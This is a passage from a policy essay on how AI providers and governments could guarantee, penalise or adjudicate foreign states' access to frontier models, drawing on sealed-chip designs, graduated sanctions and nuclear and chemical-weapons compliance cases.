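It would be expensive. Abecassis and colleagues projected that the computing cluster for a leading model would cost $20.6 billion by 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025. In October 2025 the United States had about 14 times as much AI computing power as the other G7 countries combined. The blueprint relies on planned European data centres with more than 100,000 AI chips each, on better techniques and on attracting researchers home. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, in *Access is Not Safety* (2026), also favoured a partnership but were more cautious about its means. They wrote that Europe had roughly a tenth of America's working AI computing power and that a large gap would probably remain through 2030. New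 methods let data centres in several countries train one model together, but nobody had yet shown that the most promising of them work at the scale of the largest models. Hatz also co-wrote the blueprint, so the two proposals are not independent judgements that the plan would succeed.

The members would still have to buy chips from outside suppliers, who could refuse to sell them the hardware for their next model even though they couldn't switch off the current one.

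Joint ownership gives each member state a right to the model, but the original dilemma returns when the members decide where it runs and who can stop it. If each of them keeps a usable copy of the weights, the others can't stop a member whose intelligence service uses the model to attack a neighbour. If one member hosts the model for everybody, it can cut off the rest, even if the founding treaty guarantees them access. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey thought the main advantage of joint ownership was a say in how the model is trained and tested, which a customer never gets. They acknowledged that a partnership would not favour safety by default.

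A leading state may have little reason to welcome joint ownership of AI by other states. It would offer access to get others to stop racing, but a partnership that excludes it adds another competitor. Joint ownership may well be the best choice for states that have given up on getting a credible promise of access, but it doesn't make it any easier to trade access for restraint.

### A model sealed inside the recipient's chips

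Onni Aarne and James Petrie describe a way to keep that trade in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. A leading state could place its model on tamper-resistant chips owned by other states, with no way to take it back. The recipients could use the model in complete privacy but could not extract its weights or remove its safeguards. If this worked, the recipients would be safe from a wrongful cutoff, and the provider would not have to worry about the model spreading.

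*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which each AI chip sits in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that handles everything passing in or out. The provider encrypts the model so that only certain enclosures can decrypt it, and the second processor lets it run only with the agreed safeguards in place. If somebody tampers with the enclosure, it erases its secret keys. The designers would keep the tamper response separate from the rest of the system so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

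Running encrypted weights on today's locked chips usually requires keys from a service that can refuse to issue the next one. To make access irrevocable, designers would instead build in a short list of uses that the chip always permits, even after every other permission has lapsed. Petrie and colleagues call this list a baseline ruleset and compare it to a bill of rights. Governments could add a particular model, with particular safeguards, to the list by signing it once.

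The recipient would still need to know that the chips contain no hidden switch. Aarne and Petrie want the design to be public, with international inspectors in the factories and tests on a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors tested one device in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 sabotaged devices. Other checks would have to detect any sabotage that the sampling missed. The provider has a harder problem, because a recipient that compromised a single device might obtain the whole model. Petrie and colleagues thought reaching a very high standard of physical security could take several years.

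Even a perfect enclosure would not make access permanent. Chips wear out, and the recipient can't move sealed weights to ordinary chips as it could with plain weights. Unless the agreement guarantees a supply of approved replacements, access lasts only as long as the first chips delivered keep working.

The design also does not cover models trained later. Aarne and Petrie considered a rule under which the provider's own chips would not run a newly trained model until the provider had shared it with the others. This would answer the commitment problem, because the provider could not use the new model to get ahead and then break its promise to share it. They thought the rule would be hard to implement without a trusted third party to hold the model in escrow, and that states would more likely have to enforce sharing by other means.

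### What sealed safeguards can stop

The design is better at preventing broken promises than misuse. A recipient that has promised not to pass the model on can't pass it on if the weights never leave the enclosure in readable form. The second processor could also block large training runs, because training a model involves recognisably different computation from running one. Aarne and Petrie suggest that simple detectors might also pick out some especially dangerous kinds of biological data.

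Cyberattack is much harder to prevent, because the computation may be the same whether the purpose is legitimate or not. Suppose the recipient's water company uses the same pump controllers as the water utility in the neighbouring country. The company asks the model to find flaws in the controllers so that it can repair them, and the recipient's intelligence service asks for the same flaws so that it can break into the utility's systems. The request and the answer can be identical, and the two differ in what they do with the answer after it leaves the chip. Aarne and Petrie use a similar example and conclude that their hardware can't simply detect and prevent malicious use.

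The provider could have the safeguards block all such requests, but the water company would then lose one of the best tools for its own defence. Defensive uses like this are much of why European governments wanted the most capable models. Alternatively, the provider could allow all the requests and accept that some will help attackers. If access is irrevocable, the provider has to choose at delivery, before anyone knows how the recipient will behave, and cannot change the choice later.

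A third possibility is to give the chip the missing information by having an outside party check who is making the request and why, then approve or refuse it. Aarne and Petrie point out that this party would gain considerable power, since it could in effect decide case by case what the recipient may do. The recipient would again depend on someone else's approval for those requests.

Privacy makes it even harder for the provider to respond. The provider never sees the requests, so it would probably learn of the break-in from the victim. By then, as with plain weights, it could not end the access.

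### When a safeguard turns out to be faulty

Safeguards also have faults that testers miss. A provider that hosts its model can fix a fault for every customer as soon as it discovers it. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could reliably fix a loophole in a baseline ruleset, because it would be hard to force users to install the fix. They also call it risky to approve a model irrevocably because some dangers come to light only after release, which is the same reason supporters of a cutoff power give.

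Someone therefore needs the power to change the safeguards, and how secure the recipient's access is depends on the form that power takes. If the chip must install a newly signed update every few months to keep working, whoever signs the updates can end access by declining to sign. If updates are voluntary, the recipient keeps its access but can choose which ones to install. It will probably accept an update that keeps criminals from abusing its tax office's chatbot, but it has no reason to accept one that stops its intelligence service from doing something useful.

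Aarne and Petrie also discuss a ratchet, under which the rules can only become more permissive. The provider would begin with tight restrictions and relax them as it gained confidence. This protects the recipient from new restrictions and lets the provider avoid granting too much at the start. But a ratchet can't correct a rule that was too loose from the beginning, so the provider has to be right about each permission when it grants it.

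The third route therefore can't fully satisfy both sides for a recent model with strong hacking skills. If nobody can force an update, faults the provider missed can remain in use, and if somebody can, the recipient's access depends on that party's restraint. The design is more promising for older models. A provider could host a model for two years, watch how people misuse it, fix the faults it finds and only then add the model to the permanent list. By then, the provider would know many of the model's dangers, and other states might already have systems that can defend against it.

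Hospitals and tax offices could do much of their work with such a model. But the longer the provider waits to be sure the model is safe, the less the permanent copy is worth when it arrives. A state that expects to receive only outdated models may prefer to keep its own programme, as in the invented example.

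## Graded penalties for misuse and for wrongful cutoff

Another approach leaves both kinds of breach possible but penalizes each. A recipient that misuses the model loses a little access for a small offence and more for a serious one. A provider that cuts off a blameless recipient faces a penalty that increases with the length and scope of the cutoff.

### Penalties that start small

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared fisheries, irrigation water and pasture for generations without exhausting them. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) lists what their rules had in common. Communities that failed usually lacked these features, according to *Ostrom Design Principles*, a summary from the Ostrom Workshop, the research centre she co-founded. One of the features is graduated sanctions, under which a farmer who takes water out of turn might pay a token fine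 the first time and lose the right to water only after many offences.

A later version of Ostrom's list, *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, bases the penalty on the seriousness and context of the offence. Van Klingeren and Buskens (2024), in *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*, base it on the offender's history. An access agreement needs to consider both. A state that blacks out a city shouldn't receive only a warning just because its record is clean, and a tenth small intrusion should bring a heavier penalty than the first.

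Starting with small penalties makes sense for AI access because the provider may have misread what it saw, and a mistaken warning does little harm. A threat to cut off all access over a minor offence is also hard to believe, since carrying it out would lose the provider a customer and alarm the others. If every offence led to a full cutoff, a recipient that had already committed a small one would have nothing more to lose by committing a large one.

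Later case studies have broadly supported Ostrom's list, but it is less clear that graduated penalties work better than strict ones. Shimao and Nakamaru (2013), in *Strict or Graduated Punishment?*, simulated players who contribute to a common pot and can punish those who give too little. Unsuccessful players tend to die, and the survivors' offspring replace them. Strict punishment produced more cooperation when players dealt only with their neighbours, while graduated punishment produced more when any player could meet any other. An access agreement isn't much like either case, because one provider does most of the punishing.

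Ostrom's communities also had rules that made the sanctions tolerable. Most people affected by the rules could help change them, and the monitors were at least partly accountable to the users. The farmers might have been less willing to pay their fines to an upstream landowner who wanted the water. An AI provider that monitors the traffic, judges the offence and sets the penalty is not accountable to the recipients.

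### Whether states comply without punishment

Scholars disagree about how much penalties help keep states to their agreements. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argued that states seldom break treaties on purpose, and that more often the text is ambiguous, the government lacks the money or expertise to comply, or the change takes longer than expected. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of these chemicals as it required. Most of the others were developing countries, and a group of experts found that they couldn't do so without technical help, so fining them would have achieved little.

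Chayes and Chayes also thought sanctions were costly, hard to organise and of doubtful use, even against a deliberate breach. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of each side's territory, but the Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The United States raised the matter for years and linked it to progress on later arms agreements. Eventually the Soviet Union admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar, and the treaty stayed in force throughout. But some observers thought the United States had encouraged the breach by not reacting when earlier Soviet radars went up as far as 400 kilometres inside the border.

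Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that states may comply so well because they sign easy treaties. They imagined a school orchestra that rehearses far less after a budget cut. It makes no more mistakes than before because it has switched to easier music, but the school board concludes that rehearsals don't matter. Downs and colleagues therefore measured a treaty's depth by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. By that measure, SALT II, a nuclear arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, was shallow. It let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70%, so neither side gave up much by complying.

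They illustrated the argument with a model of two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100% without an agreement. Once the countries agree to cut tariffs, either can gain by cheating until the other goes back to high tariffs for a set number of periods. A punishment of two periods is enough to protect a 5% cut. Deeper cuts increase the temptation to cheat faster than they increase the benefits of the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. Under the model's assumptions, even a permanent punishment can't protect a cut of more than about 37%.

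The punishment works if the offender loses more from it, on average, than the offence gained them, regardless of the victim's loss. In the invented example from the case for a cutoff power, misuse gained the recipient 30, and the provider responded to it 60% of the time. The penalty must therefore exceed 50, because a 60% chance of losing 50 is an average loss of 30. The same threshold applies whether the neighbour lost 5 or 500.

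An access guarantee that asks a state to close its AI programme is a deep agreement. It probably needs real penalties, because the state gives up a great deal by complying and might gain a great deal by cheating. Trade agreements have likewise added stronger penalties as they deepened. Downs and colleagues noted that GATT, the old world trade regime, used sanctions only once in its history, partly because the accused country could veto them. When governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made retaliation much harder to block. Treaties on trade and finance have since achieved their aims more consistently than those on the environment or human rights, though the two groups may differ in other ways too.

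Many alleged offences under an access guarantee will still be of the kind Chayes and Chayes described. A ban on cyberattack may leave unclear whether a ministry can test a foreign company's software used in its own hospitals. A small government may not know what its contractors do with their accounts. *Paths to Compliance* (2003) argues from the European Union's experience that help and penalties work best together. The European Commission first writes to a government it suspects of breaking EU law, then sets out its case with a deadline before going to court, where the government may eventually face a fine. Most of the early steps let a government explain itself or correct an honest mistake before it faces the later ones, which give deliberate violators a reason to stop.

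### A ladder for AI access

In *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, Chavez (2026) proposed that the US government bind itself to rules of this kind for allies and trusted partners, if they keep their own security commitments. The government could cut off a partner only for listed reasons, such as evading sanctions, passing technology to banned users, prohibited military or intelligence use, a serious security breach or the theft of model weights. Existing rules allow it to revoke an export licence "in whole or in part, without notice". Chavez would require it to give notice and a chance to fix the problem first, except in narrowly defined emergencies. It would also have to say which legal authority it was using, so it couldn't pass off its own decision as a company enforcing its terms of service.

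Chavez would allow a full cutoff only after lesser steps, such as slowing the service or handing it over under supervision. Combining this approach with the narrower restrictions O'Brien and colleagues described suggests seven escalating steps.

| Step | What the provider does | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | States the suspected offence, its evidence and its legal authority | An explanation that accounts for the evidence |
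| Time to cure | Sets a deadline for stopping the offence and repairing the cause | Proof of the repair |
| Closer monitoring | Keeps fuller logs and reviews risky requests | A fixed period without another offence |
| Loss of the dangerous capability | Blocks the tasks that made the offence possible, such as finding software flaws | An inspection of the unit responsible |
| Reduced capacity | Limits how much computing non-essential users get | Payment for the damage and a further clean period |
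| Supervised handover | Moves essential services to an operator the offender doesn't control | Evidence that the government no longer routes requests through them |
| Full cutoff | Ends everything except the protected essential services | The staged return set out in the agreement |

The provider wouldn't have to start at the lowest step. A serious security breach might lead straight to the fourth, while a late report might never go beyond the second. Who judges each step matters a great deal, because a provider that decides alone can call any violation serious.

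Chavez added a rule for cases where the concern is a model rather than a particular customer. The government would have to justify the breadth of a restriction and choose the narrowest form that meets the concern. The June 2026 order against Anthropic would probably have broken this rule. It followed a reported jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Officials feared the jailbreak could help with cyberattacks, while Anthropic called it narrow and fixable. The order named no offender and applied to every foreign national, including those at allied institutions. Under Chavez's rule, the government might have started by restricting the hacking tasks.

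A provider can apply the full range of graded penalties only when it hosts the model. If it supplies encrypted weights, it can reduce capacity by refusing new keys for some of the machines, but it usually can't tell which users to restrict. If it supplies unencrypted weights, it can still send notices and withhold future models, but it can't impose the penalties in between.

### One case, up and down the ladder

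If an account at the recipient's interior ministry keeps asking the hosted model for flaws in a pump controller, the provider sends a notice that identifies the account and gives the ministry 30 days to answer. If the ministry was testing its own country's waterworks, it can end the matter by showing the water company's written permission.

This ministry has no such permission. It says that an employee exceeded instructions, and promises to stop. The provider accepts this, sets a deadline for new internal controls and keeps fuller logs for six months. In the third month, the neighbouring country finds an intruder in its water utility who used flaws that the model had described to the ministry. The provider now blocks hacking tasks for all the recipient's security agencies. The water company can still use the model to repair its own pumps, although a reviewer checks its requests.

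A few weeks later, questions about the neighbour's power grid start arriving through a hospital's account. The provider blocks hacking tasks there too and halves the computing available to government offices with no essential function. When the questions move to the tax office's account, an outside operator takes over the accounts of the hospitals and the tax office so that the intelligence service can't hide its requests among theirs. The provider then cuts off everybody else, but hospital doctors can still ask the model about a patient's scans.

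The recipient might then want its penalties reduced. It removes the head of the intelligence service, lets inspectors examine the machines the service used, and pays the neighbour for the damage. After a month, the ordinary ministries get a basic service. After three months without another offence, they get their full capacity, and the hospitals and tax office take back control of their accounts. The security agencies wait longest for the hacking tools, perhaps two years.

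The agreement should set out the steps for lifting penalties as precisely as the steps for imposing them. Pauly's assurance dilemma applies to every step, because a recipient that expects the punishment to continue whatever it does has little reason to stop. Restoring access gradually also protects the provider. If the new head of the intelligence service turns out to be no better than the old one, the provider will have restored only the less dangerous uses and can withdraw them again.

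The provider in this example had unusually good evidence. If the service had asked its questions in small pieces from many accounts, or had used a second supplier's model for part of the work, the provider might never have gone beyond closer monitoring. A patient offender can also keep each intrusion small enough to receive only the lighter penalties, which is one reason to consider an offender's history as well as the seriousness of its latest offence.

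### The uses that stay on

Chavez would keep AI systems running for essential public services such as health care even after a full cutoff. When a provider hosts the systems, this is another promise, because the provider can still close the hospitals' accounts. Petrie and colleagues would build a baseline ruleset, a permanent list of permitted uses, into chips, which could make the promise firmer.

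In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie also considered a floor based on size. A chip that could confirm it belonged to a small cluster with slow network connections would run any computation. They would set the limit at roughly what criminals could get anyway, such as a small cluster of consumer chips, so that the exemption added little danger. A clinic might run a modest model on such a cluster, but it probably wouldn't be enough for a national tax office. They expected such fallback rules to be technically very challenging in early versions of the hardware.

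A protected floor also makes the heaviest penalty lighter, since the recipient can no longer lose everything. Suppose that the floor is worth F to the recipient. Misuse then puts only V − F at risk, where V is the value of full access, and the earlier condition for a threat to work becomes

(p − q) × (V − F) > g

where p and q are again the chances of a cutoff after misuse and despite good behaviour, and g is the gain from misuse. With V at 100, g at 30, p at 60% and no wrongful cutoffs, the threat works as long as the floor is worth less than 50. If the provider also cuts off well-behaved recipients 10% of the time, the limit falls to 40. A provider that behaves well can therefore afford to protect more of the recipient's uses.

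The floor should cover uses that people can't do without and that help an attacker least. Reading scans and drafting patient notes easily qualify. Whether to include defending the hospital's network is harder to decide, because the model finds the same flaws for a defender as for an attacker. An older model might handle most of the medical work, and the hospital could lose the newest security tools along with everyone else. The hospital would be more exposed to foreign hackers during the cutoff, and patients who had nothing to do with the offence would bear the risk.

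### What a wrongful cutoff should cost

Notice periods and listed grounds don't protect a recipient if the provider can ignore them without penalty. The simplest penalty is compensation. A company's contract usually offers no remedy when a government orders the cutoff, so the government that can give the order would have to promise the compensation itself.

Compensation has to arrive quickly enough for the recipient to buy a substitute for the AI that reads its scans. The provider's government could deposit money in a third country when it signs the agreement, with part of it going to the recipient as soon as essential services stop. A recipient with money for a replacement can also hold out longer over the fishing rights. The deposit is more useful than a promise to pay later, which the government could break just as it could break its promise of access.

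The amount a provider pays should depend on what it did. A very large penalty for every mistaken cutoff would make the provider afraid to act on good but incomplete evidence, so misuse would go unpunished more often. In the condition above, this would lower p as well as q. A provider that mistakenly suspends one account for two days and restores it after an explanation should pay little or nothing. One that mistakenly cuts off a whole country for a month should pay a lot, and more if it skipped the notice or demanded something unrelated to the alleged offence.

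In May 2026, Leicht's *Cut Off* proposed a penalty that doesn't depend on anyone agreeing to pay it. American allies would offer AI companies cheap energy, or a direct energy supply, for data centres on their territory. In return, the companies would sign contracts to always provide their most capable models. If a company broke the contract, the host could cut the power, leaving the company's expensive data centre idle. If the US government forced the company to break it, Leicht expected "an angry lobby of domestic tech companies" to push back in Washington.

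Leicht thought buyers would need something like this because they have less bargaining power than they had with older software. A software company can serve another country at almost no extra cost, but every additional user of an advanced model takes up scarce chips. When capacity runs short, a foreign customer that only pays the normal price is easy to drop, whereas a country that supplies energy helps relieve the shortage.

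The arrangement gives the host leverage, much as the Dutch have leverage through the machines that chipmakers need. Its strength depends on how much of the company's investment is in the host's territory and how easily the company could move the chips elsewhere. The investor also has to accept the risk. Leicht conceded that the incentive would have to match that risk, so a small or poor country may find the required incentive too large. The host could abuse its leverage too, for example by cutting power to the chips after the company justifiably cuts off its access. This penalty therefore also depends on who decides whether a cutoff was justified.

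### The assurance to the United Arab Emirates

A provider that wrongly cuts off access may also damage its reputation. The United States has promised the United Arab Emirates continued access to American AI chips as long as the Emirates keep to agreed security terms. Chavez reported that officials called the promise "ironclad" after the first meeting of the two governments' working group in spring 2026. The promise isn't a law, and it does not rule out cutoffs in general. But Chavez thought that reversing it without a compelling reason would harm the United States in ways it might otherwise avoid, because officials had made the commitment publicly and repeatedly.

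That seems right, though incomplete. Other buyers can compare what officials said with what they later do, and a government that breaks an "ironclad" promise to a favoured customer will find it harder to convince others of its next one. But nobody knows how large this effect is, and it depends partly on how plainly the government breaks its word. Vague terms make a breach easier to dispute. The assurance covers chips, for instance, so the government could withdraw a model without formally breaking the assurance. Washington could also justify a cutoff by disputing whether the Emirates had met the security terms.

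A later administration may worry less about damage to its reputation from a wrongful cutoff, since it can blame its predecessor for promising access. Chavez noted that President Trump revoked the previous administration's order on AI safety testing on his first day back in office. The government's power to cut off access comes from laws that only Congress can repeal, but the limits on that power often rest on an executive order or a programme that the next president can drop overnight. Chavez therefore wanted to try out the rules in government-backed export deals first and write them into law once they had worked. Until Congress acts, the threat of reputational damage is better than no penalty, but it is weakest after a change of government, when the recipient may need it most.

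### A promise with a price for breaking it

The penalty discussed so far is meant to stop the provider from breaking its word. Economists and political scientists have also studied agreements that allow a party to break its word if it accepts a large enough penalty. Susanne Lohmann set out the idea in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992). A government wants the public to believe that it will keep inflation low, so it appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. It keeps the power to overrule the banker but faces a penalty for using it. In normal times the penalty outweighs the benefit of overruling, so the public can trust the banker's policy. In a severe crisis the benefit would outweigh the penalty, and the banker, who knows this, loosens policy before the government has to step in.

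Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner applied similar reasoning to trade in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). A government that signs a trade agreement can't tell how strongly its voters or industries will later demand protection from imports. An escape clause lets it suspend its obligations for a while if it accepts a penalty, such as compensating its partners. Without a penalty, governments would use the clause all the time and the agreement would mean little. But if escape were impossible, a government under extreme pressure might abandon the whole agreement. With a moderate penalty, governments comply in ordinary years, suspend their obligations in the worst ones and then return. They are also more willing to sign.

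A set penalty for cutting off access could make a guarantee easier for a provider to accept. A US president may refuse to promise never to cut off an ally but agree to pay a stated sum for doing so. The ally gets a weaker but perhaps more believable promise, because it doesn't require the provider to act against its own vital interests. The provider would cut off access and pay whenever the cutoff was worth more to it than the price. If it threatens a cutoff in a dispute over fishing rights, and the price is higher than the rights are worth, it has no reason to carry out the threat, and the recipient can safely ignore it.

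However, the price allows whichever cutoffs the provider wants enough to pay for. In trade this is roughly what the parties intend, since the clause exists to deal with strong domestic pressure. In an access agreement, the provider may want a cutoff most when it is least justified. It might gladly pay to weaken a blameless recipient during a territorial dispute, but pay nothing to stop the attack on the neighbour's water utility, because the neighbour bears the harm and the provider would lose a good customer.

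The parties can correct part of this by penalizing only wrongful cutoffs. A provider that cuts off access because of proven misuse would pay nothing, and one that does so for any other reason would pay the full penalty. The provider is then free to respond to misuse, but it has no added motive to respond when only outsiders suffer. Some other party, perhaps the victim's government, would need a right to demand that the provider act.

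### One catastrophic act

Graded penalties do little to deter a recipient that plans a single decisive attack. Its intelligence service could spend months using the AI to find flaws in a neighbour's power grid, through requests that look like routine research, and then exploit them all on the first night of an invasion. The emergency track would let the provider cut off access without notice or time to cure, but the service would already have the answers on its own computers.

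The threat of a cutoff might not deter such an attack either, because the recipient can lose no more than its access is worth. If a quick victory is worth 500 to a government and access is worth 100, even a certain and total cutoff leaves it 400 ahead. Trade sanctions or military help for the neighbour might make up the difference, but they are outside the access agreement. Escalating the penalties faster would not help, because a full cutoff is already the harshest penalty in the agreement.

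For acts this serious, the provider has to withhold the dangerous capability in advance. It could start every recipient's security agencies partway up the ladder, with hacking tasks blocked and more detailed logging, and relax these limits as trust grows. The agencies would then lack tools that are also useful for defence. The recipient may accept this if the same rule applies to all customers and the agreement states the conditions for relaxing it.

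The emergency track is hard to define well. Under a narrow definition of an emergency, the provider may have to wait for a deadline while an attack goes on, but a broad one lets it skip the lower steps whenever it likes. The officials behind the June order feared serious cyberattacks and could well have called the flaw an emergency in good faith. A sensible compromise is to let an emergency restriction take effect at once but expire within days unless the provider produces its evidence and moves the case to the ordinary ladder. A wrongful emergency cutoff would then do damage for days instead of months.

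### A cutoff worth paying for

Penalties on the provider similarly fail when the stakes are highest. A government might decide that a cutoff is worth any penalty in the agreement, most likely in a war or a crisis close to one. Even if a recipient could hold a leading AI cluster hostage, the threat might not deter a large state, which spends many times the cluster's cost on defence each year. Under Leicht's scheme, the loss would also fall first on a company, and a government that believes its security is at stake may overrule the industry's objections or compensate the company.

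A higher penalty would deter more wrongful cutoffs, but the parties can raise it only so far. A provider won't sign an agreement that could bankrupt it over a disputed fact. The more it stands to lose from an error, the longer it will wait before acting on real misuse. The penalty can probably protect a recipient in quarrels like the one over fishing rights, where the provider wants something but not desperately. It can't assure a finance ministry that the tax system will keep running through a major international crisis.

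The provider might also refuse to pay. A deposit in a third country or a data centre on the recipient's soil is stronger security than a promise, because the provider can't easily take it back. But the provider owes the money only if the cutoff was wrongful, and if it decides that question itself, it will usually find that the cutoff was not.

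## Cutoff only after a neutral body has ruled

A neutral body, meaning a court, panel or agency that neither side controls, could decide whether a violation has occurred. The provider could still cut off access, but only after the body had found a violation. The recipient would have less to fear from a change of government in the provider's country. But both sides, and the victims of any misuse, would depend on a body that might be slow, biased or unable to agree.

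### From complaint to restoration

After the break-in at the water utility, the neighbouring country might find the intruder and start the procedure by filing a complaint, which it has the right to do as a victim. The complaint would list the suspected accounts, the dates and the term of the agreement at issue.

The body then gathers evidence. The neighbour supplies the traces that the intruder left on the neighbour's machines, and the provider supplies its logs of the recipient's requests. The provider has an interest in the outcome and could alter the logs, so it should deposit a digital fingerprint of each day's logs with the body, which would expose any later change. The recipient sees the evidence and answers it, for example by showing that a contractor used the account without permission. If the recipient runs encrypted weights on its own machines, the provider has no logs, and the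 body must ask the recipient for its records.

While the case is pending, the body can order interim measures, such as blocking hacking tasks for the interior ministry while leaving hospitals' access unchanged. Its ruling decides whether anyone broke the agreement, whether the government was responsible, and how heavy the penalty should be. The provider carries out the penalty because the body cannot restrict access itself. If the provider has cut off access without cause, the body orders it to restore the service and pays the recipient from the provider's deposit.

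The loser may appeal, preferably to different judges and within a short deadline. But an appeal stage can also make the procedure unworkable. The United States blocked new appointments to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body until, in December 2019, the body had too few members to hear cases. Since then, a government that loses a trade dispute has been able to stall the ruling by appealing.

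If the recipient loses, the ruling also lists what the recipient must do to regain access. The neutral body should certify when the recipient has met those conditions, because a provider with that power could keep finding reasons to delay restoring access.

How well this works depends mainly on how much proof the body requires, who has access while it considers the case, and what happens if it can't reach a decision.

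### How much proof

Let W be the harm from cutting off an innocent recipient, and M the harm from leaving a guilty one alone. If the body thinks the recipient is guilty with probability P, a cutoff does (1 − P) × W of harm on average, and inaction does P × M. The cutoff is the lesser evil if

P > W / (W + M)

The neutral body should demand more proof for heavier penalties. Suppose, with invented figures, that unchecked misuse would do 30 units of harm and a full cutoff would do 90 to an innocent country. The body should then be more than 75% sure of misuse before ordering a cutoff. Blocking hacking tasks at one ministry might do only 10 units of harm to an innocent country, so the body would need to be just over 25% sure.

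The closest precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes nuclear energy and checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, explained that the usual standard in international fact-finding is the balance of probabilities, which means a violation is more likely than not. The governments that negotiated the Agency's standard inspection agreement realised that inspectors would hardly ever find an actual bomb, so they allowed the Agency's Board of Governors to report a state if the Agency can't verify that no diversion has taken place. A state that has hidden nuclear material has to show that it had an innocent reason, and the Board must give it every reasonable opportunity to do so. A state's refusal to cooperate is also enough for a finding against it.

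An AI body could borrow only part of this. A state must declare its nuclear material, so an undeclared stock is suspicious in itself, but nobody has to declare the questions they ask a model. A recipient also can't prove that none of the millions of answers its officials received helped an attacker. The body could reasonably ask the recipient to explain what it controls, such as who used a particular account and with whose permission, and leave the accuser to prove the rest.

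A flexible standard also invites suspicions of favouritism. South Korea (in a 2004 case) and Egypt (in a case that ran from 2005 to 2008) had failed to declare nuclear material or activities. The Board considered the breaches very serious but did not find either country non-compliant. Carlson pointed to poor training and weak regulators in both countries, which may well be the right explanation. But a state that the Board did find non-compliant could still ask whether it treats America's friends more leniently.

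Governments may accept a verdict more readily if the question is narrow. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* discusses a council of experts that would decide when restrictions on AI could end. It predicts that governments would dispute the council's view of something as broad as the risk of catastrophe, because they weigh the dangers differently. A neutral body could much more easily settle whether an account at the interior ministry asked the AI for the flaws that an intruder later used.

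### What delayed the nuclear rulings

Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute sets out a fairly similar procedure. Inspectors report a violation to the Director General, who passes the report to the 35-state Board. If the Board agrees, it calls on the state to correct the violation at once and informs all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state doesn't do so within a reasonable time, the Board may suspend assistance from the Agency or any member, and call for the return of materials and equipment supplied to the state. The Board can't retrieve them itself, much as an AI provider can't recall plain weights.

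In June 1994 the Board used this power to suspend all the Agency's assistance to North Korea except medical projects, and North Korea left the Agency three days later. The medical exception resembles the protected floor for hospitals.

An opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites in Iran in August 2002, but the IAEA's Board did not find Iran in non-compliance until 24 September 2005. The finding, in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005), relied on breaches that the Director General had already described on 10 November 2003, so lack of proof was not the main obstacle for the last 22 months. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran. According to Langenbach, they wanted "objective guarantees" that it would not use its programme for weapons. Iran voluntarily suspended its enrichment work in November 2004. In August 2005,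 it restarted a plant that prepares uranium for enrichment, and the Board made its finding the next month.

By then, according to the same resolution, Iran had made good progress in correcting the old breaches, but important questions remained open. The Board apparently timed its ruling to suit the negotiations. It also put off its report to the Security Council until February 2006. A recipient of AI access would have good reason to fear such timing, because the neutral body could wait to rule on an old offence until relations soured. A deadline for ruling on each complaint, after which the case closes, would help.

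The Board approved the finding by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, according to the IAEA's *Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2005). The Iranian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2005) dismissed it as pressure "by certain powers with excessive ambitions". The complaint was self-serving but had some merit, because the Statute reserves Board seats for the states most advanced in nuclear technology, so the main suppliers help judge their customers. An AI board set up the same way would give the United States and China permanent seats.

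The Syrian case took even longer. Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in September 2007, and the Board ruled on 9 June 2011 that it had been an undeclared reactor. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) gives several reasons for the delay: nobody had told the Agency about the site in good time, the bombing destroyed evidence before inspectors could see it, and Syria refused to discuss the site in any substance after they visited in June 2008. The Agency eventually concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor. China and Russia voted against the finding. Both could veto any action by the Security Council, as Arms Control Today's *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN* pointed out, and the Council took none.

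### The suspension of Syria's rights

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) took four years to penalise Syria for three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. At the time, OPCW inspectors could establish that chemical weapons had been used but not who had used them. A joint investigation with the United Nations could name attackers, but its mandate ended that November. Member states gave the OPCW the power to identify attackers in June 2018, and its new team reported on 8 April 2020. The team found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin in two of the attacks and chlorine on a hospital in the other.

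The OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021) gives the rest of the timetable. On 9 July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities behind the attacks, declare any others it still had, and resolve the gaps in its original declaration. Syria did none of this, and on 21 April 2021 the member states suspended its rights to vote, stand for election to the Council and hold office. Quinn and Masterson's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (2021) noted that the OPCW had never suspended a member's rights before.

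| Case | First evidence | Ruling | Time taken | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's undeclared nuclear work | August 2002 | 24 September 2005 | 3 years 1 month | Concealment until late 2003, then negotiations |
| Syria's undeclared reactor | September 2007 | 9 June 2011 | 3 years 9 months | Destroyed evidence and Syria's refusal to cooperate |
| Syria's chemical attacks | March 2017 | 21 April 2021 | 4 years 1 month | No power to name the attacker until June 2018, then a long investigation |

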